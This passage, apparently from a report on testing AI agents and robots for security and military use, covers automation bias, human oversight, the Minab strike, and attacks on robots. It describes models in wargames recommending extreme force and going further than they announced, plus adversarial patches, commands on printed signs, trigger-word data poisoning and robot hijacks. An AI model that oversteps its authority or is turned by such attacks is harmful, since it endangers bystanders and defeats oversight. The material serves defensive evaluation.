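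The games are good evidence that models can recommend extreme force and that wording affects how often they do. They can't show how often this would happen in a real headquarters. They also tested models and people separately, whereas in an advisory role the two work together. A more useful trial would give the same crisis to staffs with and without the model, and have judges compare the decisions without knowing which staffs had used it.

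### Keeping an agent within its authority

An agent that carries out a chain of actions can do harm before anyone reads its advice. The crisis games offer only indirect evidence about this risk. Rivera and colleagues asked their models to take no more than three actions a turn, not counting messages, but didn't strictly enforce the limit. The models mostly kept to it, which is adequate for an experiment but not for a system allowed to redirect a drone.

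An agent's description of its plan is also weak evidence of what it will do. In Payne's games, Claude usually matched its announcements at low levels of conflict, but in the middle range, which included the first nuclear moves, it went further than announced 70% of the time. This wasn't disobedience, because the game allowed bluffing, but it is a good reason for testers to check the log of actions rather than the agent's own account.

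Orders can also have unexpected effects. In the game about Taiwan, the president's priorities were to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. When Lamparth and colleagues added these priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often, which was presumably the opposite of what the order was meant to achieve. The model may have given too much weight to the first priority.

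To test whether an agent stays within its permissions, the owner can run it in a copy of the network that has no connection to real equipment. Some tasks should be impossible to finish with those permissions, so that the right response is to stop and ask. Testers should count every attempt to exceed the permissions, including those that other software blocked, because the same block may be missing elsewhere. Ordinary access controls should enforce the limits, since a written instruction is only an input to the model and cannot enforce them.

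Testers should also trace the effects of actions that the rules allow. If the depot's model is only allowed to reorder the alerts, but another program sends the robot to whichever alert is at the top, the model in effect controls the robot. A military network has many more such connections, and agents that use the same model may share its errors.

The number of tasks matters too. If 40 agents each carry out 50 tasks a day and exceed their authority once in 10,000 tasks, there will be a breach about every five days. A test of 300 tasks without a breach would show only that the rate is probably below 1%, which could still mean up to 20 breaches a day. The crisis games can't supply the rate, because their models chose moves for whole nations, while a network's agent might spend the day searching records. The owner has to measure it on the tasks and connections the agent will have.

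### The case for using them

Language models can read far more than a staff can. Elbaum and Panter add that the models let planners run many more wargames. A headquarters could use these games to look for ways a crisis might escalate by accident. It wouldn't have to trust the model's recommendations, because people could judge each scenario themselves.

Checking targets is probably the strongest use. According to the Bloomberg story published by NDTV, several targeting experts hope that software could compare target records with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. Under the revised American doctrine, AI is also expected to compare data from several platforms and help close gaps in intelligence, though the doctrine warns against relying on the output without human oversight. A public map might show a school that a military database lists as part of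 a base. The school hit in Minab stood beside a naval base, and the strike killed an estimated 120 children, but the Bloomberg story doesn't establish that an outdated record caused the strike or that such a check would have prevented it.

In a hypothetical example, a military has 10,000 target records, 100 of them out of date. A model flags 80 of these, along with 5% of the up-to-date ones, for a total of 575. Reviewing the flagged records at ten minutes each takes about 96 hours, compared with almost 1,700 hours for all 10,000. The model misses 20 outdated records, so the check can supplement the regular review but not replace it. Public maps can also be wrong, or share an old source with the military's records.

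Such a check is safer than a recommendation to strike because its false alarms mainly cause delay. That advantage disappears if officers treat unflagged records as approved. The advantage is also smaller in air defence, where a delay of a few seconds can let a missile through.

The depot's owner can start the same way, by having the model look for badges that still open doors after their holders have left. If the model finds no problem with a badge, the guard's screen should show "no conflict found" rather than "verified".

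## Keeping a person able to judge and intervene

The depot's owner relies on the guard who reads "no conflict found" to catch the system's mistakes. The guard needs enough time, information that doesn't come from the machine, the authority to refuse, a working link to the robot and a safe state the robot can fall back to. If he lacks any of these, he may still formally be a human in the loop, but many of the system's errors will get past him.

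### Enough time

Suppose a larger site has six robots that each raise ten alerts an hour, and a supervisor needs two minutes to check each alert. That makes 120 minutes of work an hour (6 × 10 × 2), but the supervisor has only 60. He can check half the alerts properly and ignore the rest, or spend a minute on each. If he presses the button every time, the log will list all 60 alerts as reviewed, including those he didn't check properly.

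A second supervisor wouldn't solve the problem, because alerts don't arrive at even intervals. Suppose they arrive at random, each takes *s* minutes to check, and a supervisor is busy for a share *u* of the time. An alert then waits on average

*us* / (2(1 − *u*))

minutes before he starts on it. The table divides the 60 alerts equally among the supervisors:

| Supervisors | Alerts an hour for each | Share of time needed | Average wait |
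|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 200% | Keeps growing |
| 2 | 30 | 100% | Keeps growing |
| 3 | 20 | 67% | 2 minutes |
| 4 | 15 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 6 | 10 | 33% | 30 seconds |

Even with six supervisors, an alert waits half a minute and then takes two minutes to check. The timer on the depot's robot gives the guard ten seconds to cancel, which is long enough to stop the robot but too short to find out whether he should.

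The owner can see from the log when guards have too little time. If a careful check takes two minutes and the guards typically decide in eight seconds, they aren't doing that check. The owner should look at the busiest hours separately, since a monthly average can hide rushed decisions in those hours.

Pilots may have even less time. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, a paper on drones that accompany crewed fighter aircraft, describes a hypothetical drone that rapidly lists targets for a fighter pilot during combat. In the rush, the pilot might not notice that the software had wrongly marked a civilian aircraft as a threat.

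Time was also central to the controversy over Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza to recommend targets. Early reports claimed that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) think this is probably wrong. Citing the Washington Post, they attribute the use of Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. But they cover the dispute only in a footnote, and both explanations could be partly true. A commander who accepts a lower confidence level gets more names, which leaves reviewers less time for each. Records of how long each review took would be better evidence than either account.

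### Information that doesn't come from the machine

The depot's detector raises about 100 false alerts a month, so a reviewer who rejects 80% of them passes about 20. If he also rejects a tenth of the correct alerts, the robot acts on about 20 harmless people and eight or nine intruders each month. About 30% of its actions are then right, compared with 9% without a reviewer. The reviewer can achieve this improvement only if he has information that the detector lacks.

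Guards who see only the picture the detector used will miss a badge hidden by a coat, just as the detector does. Their review then adds as little as a second sensor that makes the same mistakes as the first. A gate record, a call to the contractor's office or a look down the corridor would give them separate evidence. The owner can find out whether they lack such evidence by sorting the errors that pass review. If nearly all of them involve hidden badges, the guards probably can't see any more than the detector can.

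In a simulated drone war, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues found that people with little evidence of their own are easy to sway (*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, 2024). Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. A robot gave a random opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

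In the first experiment, the 135 participants reversed their identification 58% of the time when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. In the second, the 423 participants did so 67% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. The participants were civilians, and the task did not resemble real targeting. They also had only a brief memory to check the robot's opinion against, so the results apply better to a guard who can't look again than to one who can.

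The robot's humanlike appearance made little difference. Participants reversed their identification 67.9% of the time when an animated humanoid disagreed and 65.1% of the time when a plain machine disagreed in a text box. A life-size humanoid in the room had no more influence than a projected one. The owner therefore can't expect to protect people's judgment much by moving the advice from the robot to a screen.

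Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. Such measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals, but neither study tested them on decisions to fire. The measures are easy to try at the depot, where the software could hide the detector's score until the guard has entered his own judgement.

### How often people accept wrong advice

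Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied it in about 9,000 adults from nine countries. Each participant judged whether the aircraft in ten pictures were friendly or hostile, and had seven or ten seconds per picture. In most rounds, they then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong. The experimenters described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

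People with the least knowledge of AI and experience using it had an estimated 20% chance of switching after advice from the AI, compared with 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. A little familiarity may therefore be riskier than none, which is a reason not to rely on a one-hour introduction for the guards.

But many participants had good reason to switch. The advice was often right, and they had correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of five practice pictures, barely better than guessing. It is more worrying that they paid so little attention to the adviser's quality. Describing the AI as extensively tested increased switching by less than two percentage points.

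In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets switched to wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of rounds and the civilians in 9.0%, including rounds in which the advice was right. Among only the rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

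The cadets also responded more to the adviser's quality, switching almost twice as often when it had supposedly undergone extensive testing. Their training may explain these results, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of selection, or from that of AI becoming much more familiar in the three years between the surveys. The cadets were also answering a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, with none of the pressure on an officer who has a queue of targets and a general waiting.

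The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI about 45% of the time, but this probably overstates their distrust. The paper says its percentages cover rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, and it counts 516 of them. That is almost the total number of easier rounds with any AI advice, which was about 519 (236 cadets played five each and received advice in about 44%). The 45% therefore seems to count cadets as rejecting advice when they kept an answer that the AI had just confirmed.

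Experience reduces automation bias without removing it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of mammograms rated correctly from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The very experienced readers had the evidence and the skill to interpret it, so giving a reviewer good information isn't enough to prevent automation bias.

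A more reliable machine can make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people accepted more wrong advice from automation that was consistently highly accurate than from automation whose accuracy varied. If the depot's owner cuts the detector's false alarms to a tenth, the guards will get less practice at spotting them.

Tiredness also affects a person's judgement. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports an experiment on detecting undersea threats. Automatic cues did not improve detection while participants were alert. When participants were tired, their detection with cues did not decline, but they became more confident in their false alarms. The owner should therefore test the guards when they are tired as well as when they are alert.

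Most of these experiments concern people who act on wrong advice. A guard can also fail to act because the machine raised no alert, a failure the cadet experiment couldn't measure. The owner can test for this by having colleagues pose as the kinds of intruder the detector often misses and counting how many the guard notices without an alert.

### Authority to refuse

A guard may know that an alert is false and still approve the robot's response. If his manager asks him to explain every cancellation but never an approval, approving is the safer choice for him.

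Only about 9% of the depot's alerts are right, so a guard who approves 90% of them either isn't checking properly or doesn't feel free to refuse. With a system that is usually right, a high approval rate could also come from careful checking, so the owner has to plant false alerts among the real ones. If a guard rejects 40 of 50 planted alerts, his true rejection rate for false alerts is plausibly between 67% and 89%. The owner can also ask him to record his own opinion before he decides. A guard who writes "contractor" and then sends the robot anyway needs more authority to refuse rather than more training.

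An organisation's habits can weaken a person's authority to intervene, even if the rules grant it. In 2003, two accidents with the American Patriot air-defence missile killed three people on its own side. Horowitz and Kahn attribute them partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and its means of telling friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. They describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid and was made worse by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. A crew member who doubted the system would presumably have had to depart from normal practice, and quickly, because the system showed an incoming threat.

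Rejecting a machine's correct output can also kill people. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. The owner should therefore count how often the guards reject correct alerts as well as how often they accept false ones.

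### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, so the most detailed account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), relies on unnamed officials who took part in it. Other articles add little confirmation because they draw on the same interviews, which they credit to Bloomberg.

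The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. Satellite images show that walls and entrances separated it from the base by 2017, and that it had a football pitch and play markings by 2018. One intelligence analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military database. That database still listed the site as a facility of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces. Staff loaded the outdated entry into Maven with other potential targets, and the site became a recommended target for the first day.

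The officials say Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. They also say that some staff at Central Command, which carried out the attack, relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding errors in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

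The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school. The reporting also does not establish that image recognition mislabelled the building or that the strike would not have happened without AI. If the officials are right, some staff trusted Maven to perform a check, though nobody had confirmed that it did.

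A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. As these articles report them, the mission's published conclusions don't settle what part AI played.

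Many people normally review a target, including analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. If they all relied on the same outdated entry, the extra reviewers added approvals but no new evidence. This would be a common-cause failure among people, and giving each reviewer more time would have helped only if someone had used it to check another source.

A team that studies the civilians around a target might have caught the error, but nobody from Central Command's team reviewed the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for preventing civilian harm, and that team had shrunk from ten people to one. A review was not mandatory, and the Los Angeles Times notes that it might not have helped.

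Palantir has since added a function to Maven that rechecks intelligence and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work says it has already caught some anomalies. The function helps only if staff don't treat unflagged records as approved, and the same is true of the check against public maps that targeting experts had hoped for. The Pentagon should therefore measure how many outdated records the function misses.

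### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what to fire at, while it was investigating the Minab strike. It hasn't published the document, but Bloomberg reviewed it for a story carried by NDTV. A new chapter describes future AI that initiates actions while people monitor it, and says the speed of future war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

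If monitoring means the system acts unless someone stops it, the AI has a control role. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Commanders in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* similarly distinguish AI that supports the chain of steps leading to a strike from AI that controls it. These assurances describe present systems and the new chapter describes future ones, so they are compatible with the chapter but are weak evidence of what people will control in five years.

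The doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI, and an appendix says that automation can't replace human thinking. It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them. It also has new material on reducing civilian harm, although few of the specialists who did that work remain.

Commanders remain responsible for their priorities, the effects of strikes and compliance with the law, whatever tool they use. That responsibility gives them a reason to check the machine but not the means to do so. According to the doctrine, algorithms can analyse intelligence at a scale and speed far beyond human capacity. Someone monitoring such a system can't repeat its work and can only check samples or test its conclusions against other evidence. American weapons policy separately requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment",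 a phrase that doesn't specify how much time a person must have to judge.

A buyer can test whether a person monitoring the system could make an informed decision to intervene by comparing the time available to stop an action after the system announces it with the time a careful check takes. If the person has 30 seconds and a check takes two minutes, they can only guess. In missile defence, guessing may still be better than waiting, but the military should then judge the system as one that acts alone.

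Promises of human control may also raise trust in a system. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to rate hypothetical military AI systems. They placed more trust in systems that were highly precise and kept some human control. The survey measured attitudes, not errors, but it suggests a risk that officers will trust a system because someone supervises it, even when that supervisor has no time to check it.

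### When the link fails

A remote supervisor also needs a working link. The guardroom can send the depot's robot a short signal twice a second, and the robot can switch to its fallback after missing several in a row. Without this check, the robot may keep following its last command while the guard looks at a frozen picture.

A robot that needs a person's approval to act keeps waiting when the link to that person fails. A human-on-the-loop system acts unless someone cancels, so jamming the link leaves it running with no one able to cancel its actions.

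A slow link can be almost as bad. Suppose the picture takes half a second to reach the guard and his stop command takes another half second to reach the robot. Even if the guard reacts instantly, someone walking past covers about 1.5 metres during the delay. This problem appears in the log as cancellations that reached the robot after it had acted.

The fallback has to be safe wherever the link fails. The depot's robot could stop blocking people, move clear of the exit and sit down. The owner should test the fallback by cutting the link when the robot is on the stairs, then in a doorway, then halfway through a turn. If nobody can predict what the robot will do, it has no reliable safe state.

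Armies find it harder to define a safe fallback. A drone that loses its pilot can fly home, land or crash in an empty field, but all three abandon the attack, and landing may give the enemy a working drone. An air-defence battery that holds fire may let a missile through. The safer the fallback is for bystanders, the more an opponent can gain by jamming. This gives designers a strong reason to replace teleoperation with autonomy.

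In an invented example, an army launches 100 remotely piloted drones, and jamming cuts the link to 60 of them before they arrive. The pilots hit their targets with 28 of the other 40, or 70%. The army then installs software that completes an attack after the link fails and succeeds half the time. This adds 30 hits, more than doubling the total, but nobody can cancel those attacks in their last seconds.

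The opponent can respond by jamming from further away. At 25 metres a second, a drone that loses its link five kilometres from the target flies unsupervised for more than three minutes. By then the marked vehicle may have driven behind a house, so the designers let the software search for it again. If the search often fails, they have a reason to let the drone attack a similar vehicle instead, in which case the software selects the target.

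Designers can resist this pressure by having the drone trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming doesn't affect, though the cable limits its range and can snag. They can also program the drone to abandon the attack once the link has been down for a set number of seconds, or if the target leaves an area the pilot marked. The army would lose some hits, but could estimate how many from its flight records before choosing the limit. The depot's owner has a much easier choice, because when a patrol robot loses its link and sits down, a guard can usually walk over to it.

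## Protecting robots and networks against interference

When jamming cuts the link to the depot's robot, the robot sits down, but someone who took over the link could send it wherever he liked. The earlier tests measure how often the system fails by accident. They are a poor guide to how it will cope with an attacker, who can seek out the conditions in which it fails. Suppose the robot got through 3,000 trials without a failure, but none of them included a certain printed picture that makes it freeze. The failure rate may well be below 1 in 1,000 for ordinary visitors, but it is close to 100% for an intruder who carries the picture.

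An attacker can get in at several points:

| Way in | What an attacker could gain | How it might show |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | The robot freezes, misses a person or handles the wrong object | It fails in one spot and works again elsewhere |
| Instructions | The robot obeys a sign or a stranger | The log contains tasks or refusals that no guard can explain |
| Training data | Hidden behaviour that a certain word or object sets off | Not at all until someone uses the trigger |
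| Software updates | Control of every machine that installs the update | Many machines change their behaviour at once |
| Radio links | Camera pictures, the robot's position or full control | The operator loses control, or an unknown device joins the network |
| Suppliers | Any of these, through the maker's own access | The robot contacts addresses that the owner doesn't recognise |

### Altered images and text in a scene

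A printed pattern that a person would take for a poster can make a learned controller fail at its task. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), a printed patch in the camera's view cut a real robot arm's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. The simple defences tested did not suppress the attack.

An attacker doesn't need a copy of the model either. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that patches designed without access to the model made OpenVLA fail 79% to 86% of its tasks in simulation. OpenVLA failed 23.5% with no patch and 39.5% with a harmless patch, so the design of the attack patches caused most of the extra failures. The experimenters also used a printed patch to stop a real arm mid-task, and the arm carried on when they removed the patch. The depot's owner could check the log for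 similar stops, such as a robot that keeps freezing beside one noticeboard.

Written words can also mislead models that can read. In *CHAI* (2025), signs with written commands misdirected models for drone landing, driving and tracking in up to 93% of cases, and printed signs also misdirected a real robotic vehicle. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a test of 99 vision-language models in which misleading handwritten words reduced accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. The paper's own experiment used a simulated household robot.

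Defences against misleading text are better supported by evidence than defences against patches. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tried 20 misleading texts on vision-language models that direct a sorting robot. Adding a warning to the model's instructions was 75% to 100% effective, depending on the model. A second checking step was 85% to 100% effective, and covering up all text before the model received the image was 100% effective. Twenty texts are a small sample of what an attacker could write, but covering up the text should work whatever the wording, as long as the software finds all of it.

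The drawback is that the robot can no longer read real warnings. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a physical robot arm, controlled by GPT-4o, that ignored a handwritten note saying the paint on a toy was still wet, then refused a legitimate job because a nearby artwork contained the words "stop look around". A filter that checks whether text is relevant to the task handled both cases correctly, but two demonstrations are not much evidence.

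The depot's owner could let written text make the robot more careful but never less. A "wet floor" sign could then slow it down, while a sign saying "staff only, no checks needed" would have no effect. An intruder could still stop the robot with a fake warning, so the robot should alert the guard whenever a sign changes its route. Similarly, a language model that summarises messages in a command post should report any instructions it finds in them instead of following them. This matters for systems such as Ukraine's Delta, which takes in messages from civilians.

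### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can add a few demonstrations to the training data may be able to plant behaviour that ordinary tests miss. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) trained a real robot to pick up and place objects, using 320 normal episodes and three poisoned ones. With normal instructions, the robot succeeded about half the time, however much poisoned data the training included. When the instruction contained a trigger word, it locked into a fixed position and never succeeded. Training with just one poisoned episode cut its success rate with the trigger to 6.7%.

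Some attacks aim to do worse than freeze a robot. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) describes an attack that replaces five of 500 demonstrations to try to make the robot carry out a whole sequence of movements chosen by the attacker. In *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*, DeGeurin (2026) reports that a team at Binghamton University hid a trigger word in the language model that planned a robot's tasks. When someone used the word, a robot that was supposed to slice an apple cut a model of a human hand. The team says a defence it designed, also based on a language model, could catch such an attack before the robot moves.

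Reviewing the data by hand is a weak defence. If the owner reviews a random tenth of Bühler and Schutera's 323 episodes, the chance of seeing at least one of the three poisoned episodes is about 27%. A 95% chance would require reviewing about 200 episodes, and the reviewer would still have to recognise a poisoned one.

It is more practical to control who can add data and to record where each demonstration came from. Related Pentagon guidance on software took effect on 8 September 2026, according to MeriTalk. It requires the department's software teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. Such records would help investigators trace a fault, but they wouldn't reveal a hidden trigger. Teams must also treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions.

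### Security studies of Unitree's robots

In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed that an attacker within Bluetooth range could take complete control of Unitree's G1 and H1 humanoids and its four-legged Go2 and B2 robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* explains that the robots relied on built-in encryption keys, which Makris had published in July. An infected robot could also infect others nearby without anyone's help.

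The researchers had first contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September it announced that it had completed "the majority of the fixes" and would send them out soon. That left owners unsure which flaws remained. They can at least check their robot's software version against the public record kept by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency. The record lists version 1.4.4 of the humanoids' built-in software as affected.

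*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) found that the G1 sent detailed data to outside servers without the user's explicit consent. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) reports that it did so every 300 seconds. The first study lists sound and images among the data, whereas IEEE Spectrum says only that the data could include them. Unitree denied collecting private data without authorisation, according to PC Gamer. The depot's owner can check which addresses the robot contacts, though encryption may hide what it sends.

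Mayoral-Vilches founded Alias Robotics, a robot security company, so he has an interest in finding problems. But he and his colleagues call the G1's security architecture the most mature they have seen in commercial robotics, which doesn't suggest they set out to make Unitree look bad.

Unitree handled the next report better. In 2026 Olivier Laflamme found two ways to take full control of the G1 EDU, one of them starting over Bluetooth. The Bluetooth route relied on a Unitree cloud service that didn't check whether an account holder owned the robot. Unitree added the missing check within about two months and paid Laflamme $5,000, according to Paganini's *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026). In late August, The Hacker News could not confirm which software version fixed the flaws in the robot itself (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). Modern Robotics & A.I.'s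 *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that version 1.5.5.0, from 1 September, is said to block the attack, but Laflamme hasn't checked. He also warned that the attack could spread from robot to robot, though he had tested this with only two robots in one room.

Laflamme writes that someone with full control of the robot could spy through its cameras and microphones, replace its AI models or switch off its collision detection. Either of the last two changes would invalidate the owner's test results, because the robot would no longer be running the software that passed.

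### Flaws in other makers' robots

Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use, has had similar problems. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) reported that an outsider could impersonate the operator's tablet and take full control, because the link was not encrypted and did not check who was sending commands. In July 2026, a second INCIBE advisory with the same title described three more flaws in a newer version of the control app. These let someone on the robot's own Wi-Fi network watch its cameras, steer it and stop the real operator from regaining control. Neither advisory reports a fix.

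The 2026 survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* finds that security varies greatly between makers. But published flaws are a poor way to rank them, because a maker with no known flaws may have been studied less. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are affordable and easy to get.

It is more useful to ask a supplier how quickly it fixes the flaws people find. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports on a new public database in which 127 of 255 robot flaws (about 50%) had a confirmed fix by mid-November 2026, compared with 90% of the flaws in AI software.

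Finding flaws is also getting easier. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) used an AI tool to find 38 flaws in a robot lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window-cleaning robot. They say this would once have taken months of specialised research, although in their own comparison a human-led team got similar results on the exoskeleton in about five hours. Even so, the owner shouldn't assume a flaw will stay hidden just because few people understand robots.

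### When one fault reaches a whole fleet

The lawnmowers all contained the same login details, so the experimenters could have sent commands to any of the 267 then connected. In February 2026 an engineer trying to steer his own DJI robot vacuum with a game controller found that he could control about 6,700 of them around the world. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* attributes this to poor access controls on DJI's servers.

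Common-cause failures, in which one fault affects many machines, can happen without an attacker. If a manufacturer's update causes 1,000 patrol robots to mistake a new uniform for an intruder's clothes, all of them will make that mistake on the day the army issues the uniform.

Human guards' errors are spread more evenly over time than the failures of robots that share a model. Suppose 1,000 guards each have a 1% chance of making a serious error on a given night. If their errors are independent, about ten guards will make one each night, and very rarely more than 20. Now suppose 1,000 robots share a model that fails in a condition that occurs on 1% of nights. They also average ten failures a night, but all 1,000 fail together on about one night in 100. An army can cover for ten guards' errors much more easily than for the failure of 1,000 robots at once.

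Most fleets fall between these extremes. For *n* machines that each fail with probability *p*, and whose failures have a correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the number of failures is

√(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ))

With 1,000 robots and a 1% nightly failure rate, the standard deviation of the number that fail each night is about 3 if failures are independent, 32 if their correlation is 0.1 and 99 if the robots always fail together. At a correlation of 0.1, the share of the fleet that fails varies as much from night to night as it would among only ten independent robots. A buyer who relies on a large fleet to protect against failures therefore gets much less protection than its size suggests.

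Guards aren't fully independent of one another either, because they share training and orders. Several reviewers can also trust the same outdated record, as may have happened before the strike on Minab. But it is hard to make 1,000 people start making the same new mistake overnight, and some of them will probably notice if an order makes no sense.

A shared system lets the maker correct every machine at once, whereas retraining 1,000 guards takes months. The owner can keep much of this benefit by updating ten robots first and the rest a week later. This would catch an update that makes robots fall over, but not one with a hidden trigger. The delay also leaves the other 990 robots exposed for another week if the update fixes a flaw that attackers already know about.

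### What each defence costs

Isolation from outside networks is probably the best first step at the depot, because it blocks remote attackers and stops data from reaching the maker. Mayoral-Vilches advises Unitree owners to use a separate Wi-Fi network and switch off Bluetooth, though he adds that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real". Isolation doesn't protect against misleading signs or dishonest employees. It also rules out models that run in the cloud, and someone has to bring each update to the robots by hand. At half an hour per robot, updating 40 robots takes 20 hours, so a busy owner may put off the most important updates.

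Armies face the same conflict between isolating their networks and getting outside help. Each account they give an outside company makes the system easier to maintain but gives an attacker another way in. MeriTalk reports that in October 2026 Emil Michael ordered a review of how commercial AI and cloud companies can work on the Pentagon's classified networks, including how they get accounts and reach customers' data.

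Signed updates protect a robot against software from strangers. The maker adds a cryptographic signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, and the robot refuses any update without a valid one. The exoskeleton and the window cleaner lacked this protection. The exoskeleton used only a checksum, which detects accidental damage but not deliberate changes, because anyone who alters the software can recalculate it. A signature doesn't help if the maker signs a faulty or poisoned model, or if someone steals the key. Signing also makes the owner dependent on the maker, since nobody else can sign an update if the company goes out of business.

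A separate safety controller without learned parts can limit the damage however an attacker got in. One common kind, a safety filter, replaces each movement the learned policy proposes with the nearest one that keeps the robot a set distance from obstacles. The filter is mathematically guaranteed to keep that distance only if such a movement exists and the engineers chose the right settings for the task and the building.

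Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Accident*, found situations in which each of seven such filters failed, both in simulation and on a real Unitree G1. The filters considered only the current step, so they could avoid one collision by moving the robot into a position from which it couldn't avoid the next. An attacker could cause this with a series of requests that each looked legitimate. The depot's owner should therefore limit who can give the robot tasks and test sequences of tasks as well as single ones. The drawbacks are engineering work at each site, repeated when the furniture moves, and a robot that stops more often than it needs to. The controller should also run on its own computer, since an attacker who takes over the main one could otherwise switch the controller off.

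Buying robots from several suppliers lowers the chance that all of them fail but raises the chance that at least one does. If two makers' robots each have a 5% chance of a serious security failure in a year, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 9.75% and the chance that both fail is 0.25%. Real failures may not be independent. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) describes a patch attack that, in tests on five robot policies, also worked on policies it wasn't designed for. Different brands may also use the same open model or training data. Chinese makers account for about 95% of humanoid shipments, so a buyer who wants to avoid Chinese suppliers has few alternatives. A second supplier also requires its own spare parts and another 500 hours of trials.

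Rehearsing without the AI helps guards cope when it fails, even if nobody foresaw the cause. The depot could switch off the robot and the detector one night a month and have colleagues play intruders. If that takes four extra guards for eight hours, it costs 32 hours of pay a month. Security may also be weaker that night. The owner also has to keep enough guards who know the building, which reduces the savings that may have justified buying the robot.

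Software failure is a harder problem for a defence network, because the software may have replaced most of the people. If 20 soldiers with Maven can do the work of a cell that once had 2,000, they can't do that much by hand when Maven fails. Rehearsing without Maven would show how many targets they can still check properly, and commanders would have to plan for that number.

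## Approving the system for use

The tests give the depot's owner error rates, fall logs and a list of known flaws, and somebody has to decide whether the results are good enough. The maker and the employer make most of that decision for a humanoid in civilian work, while senior officials and military lawyers make most of it for a weapon. Neither process fits the depot's robot well, because it is an unarmed machine for military use.

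### Approving a humanoid for civilian work

Civilian approval starts with a risk assessment. Someone lists the ways the robot could hurt people, estimates how likely and how serious each one is, and reduces the risks that are too high.

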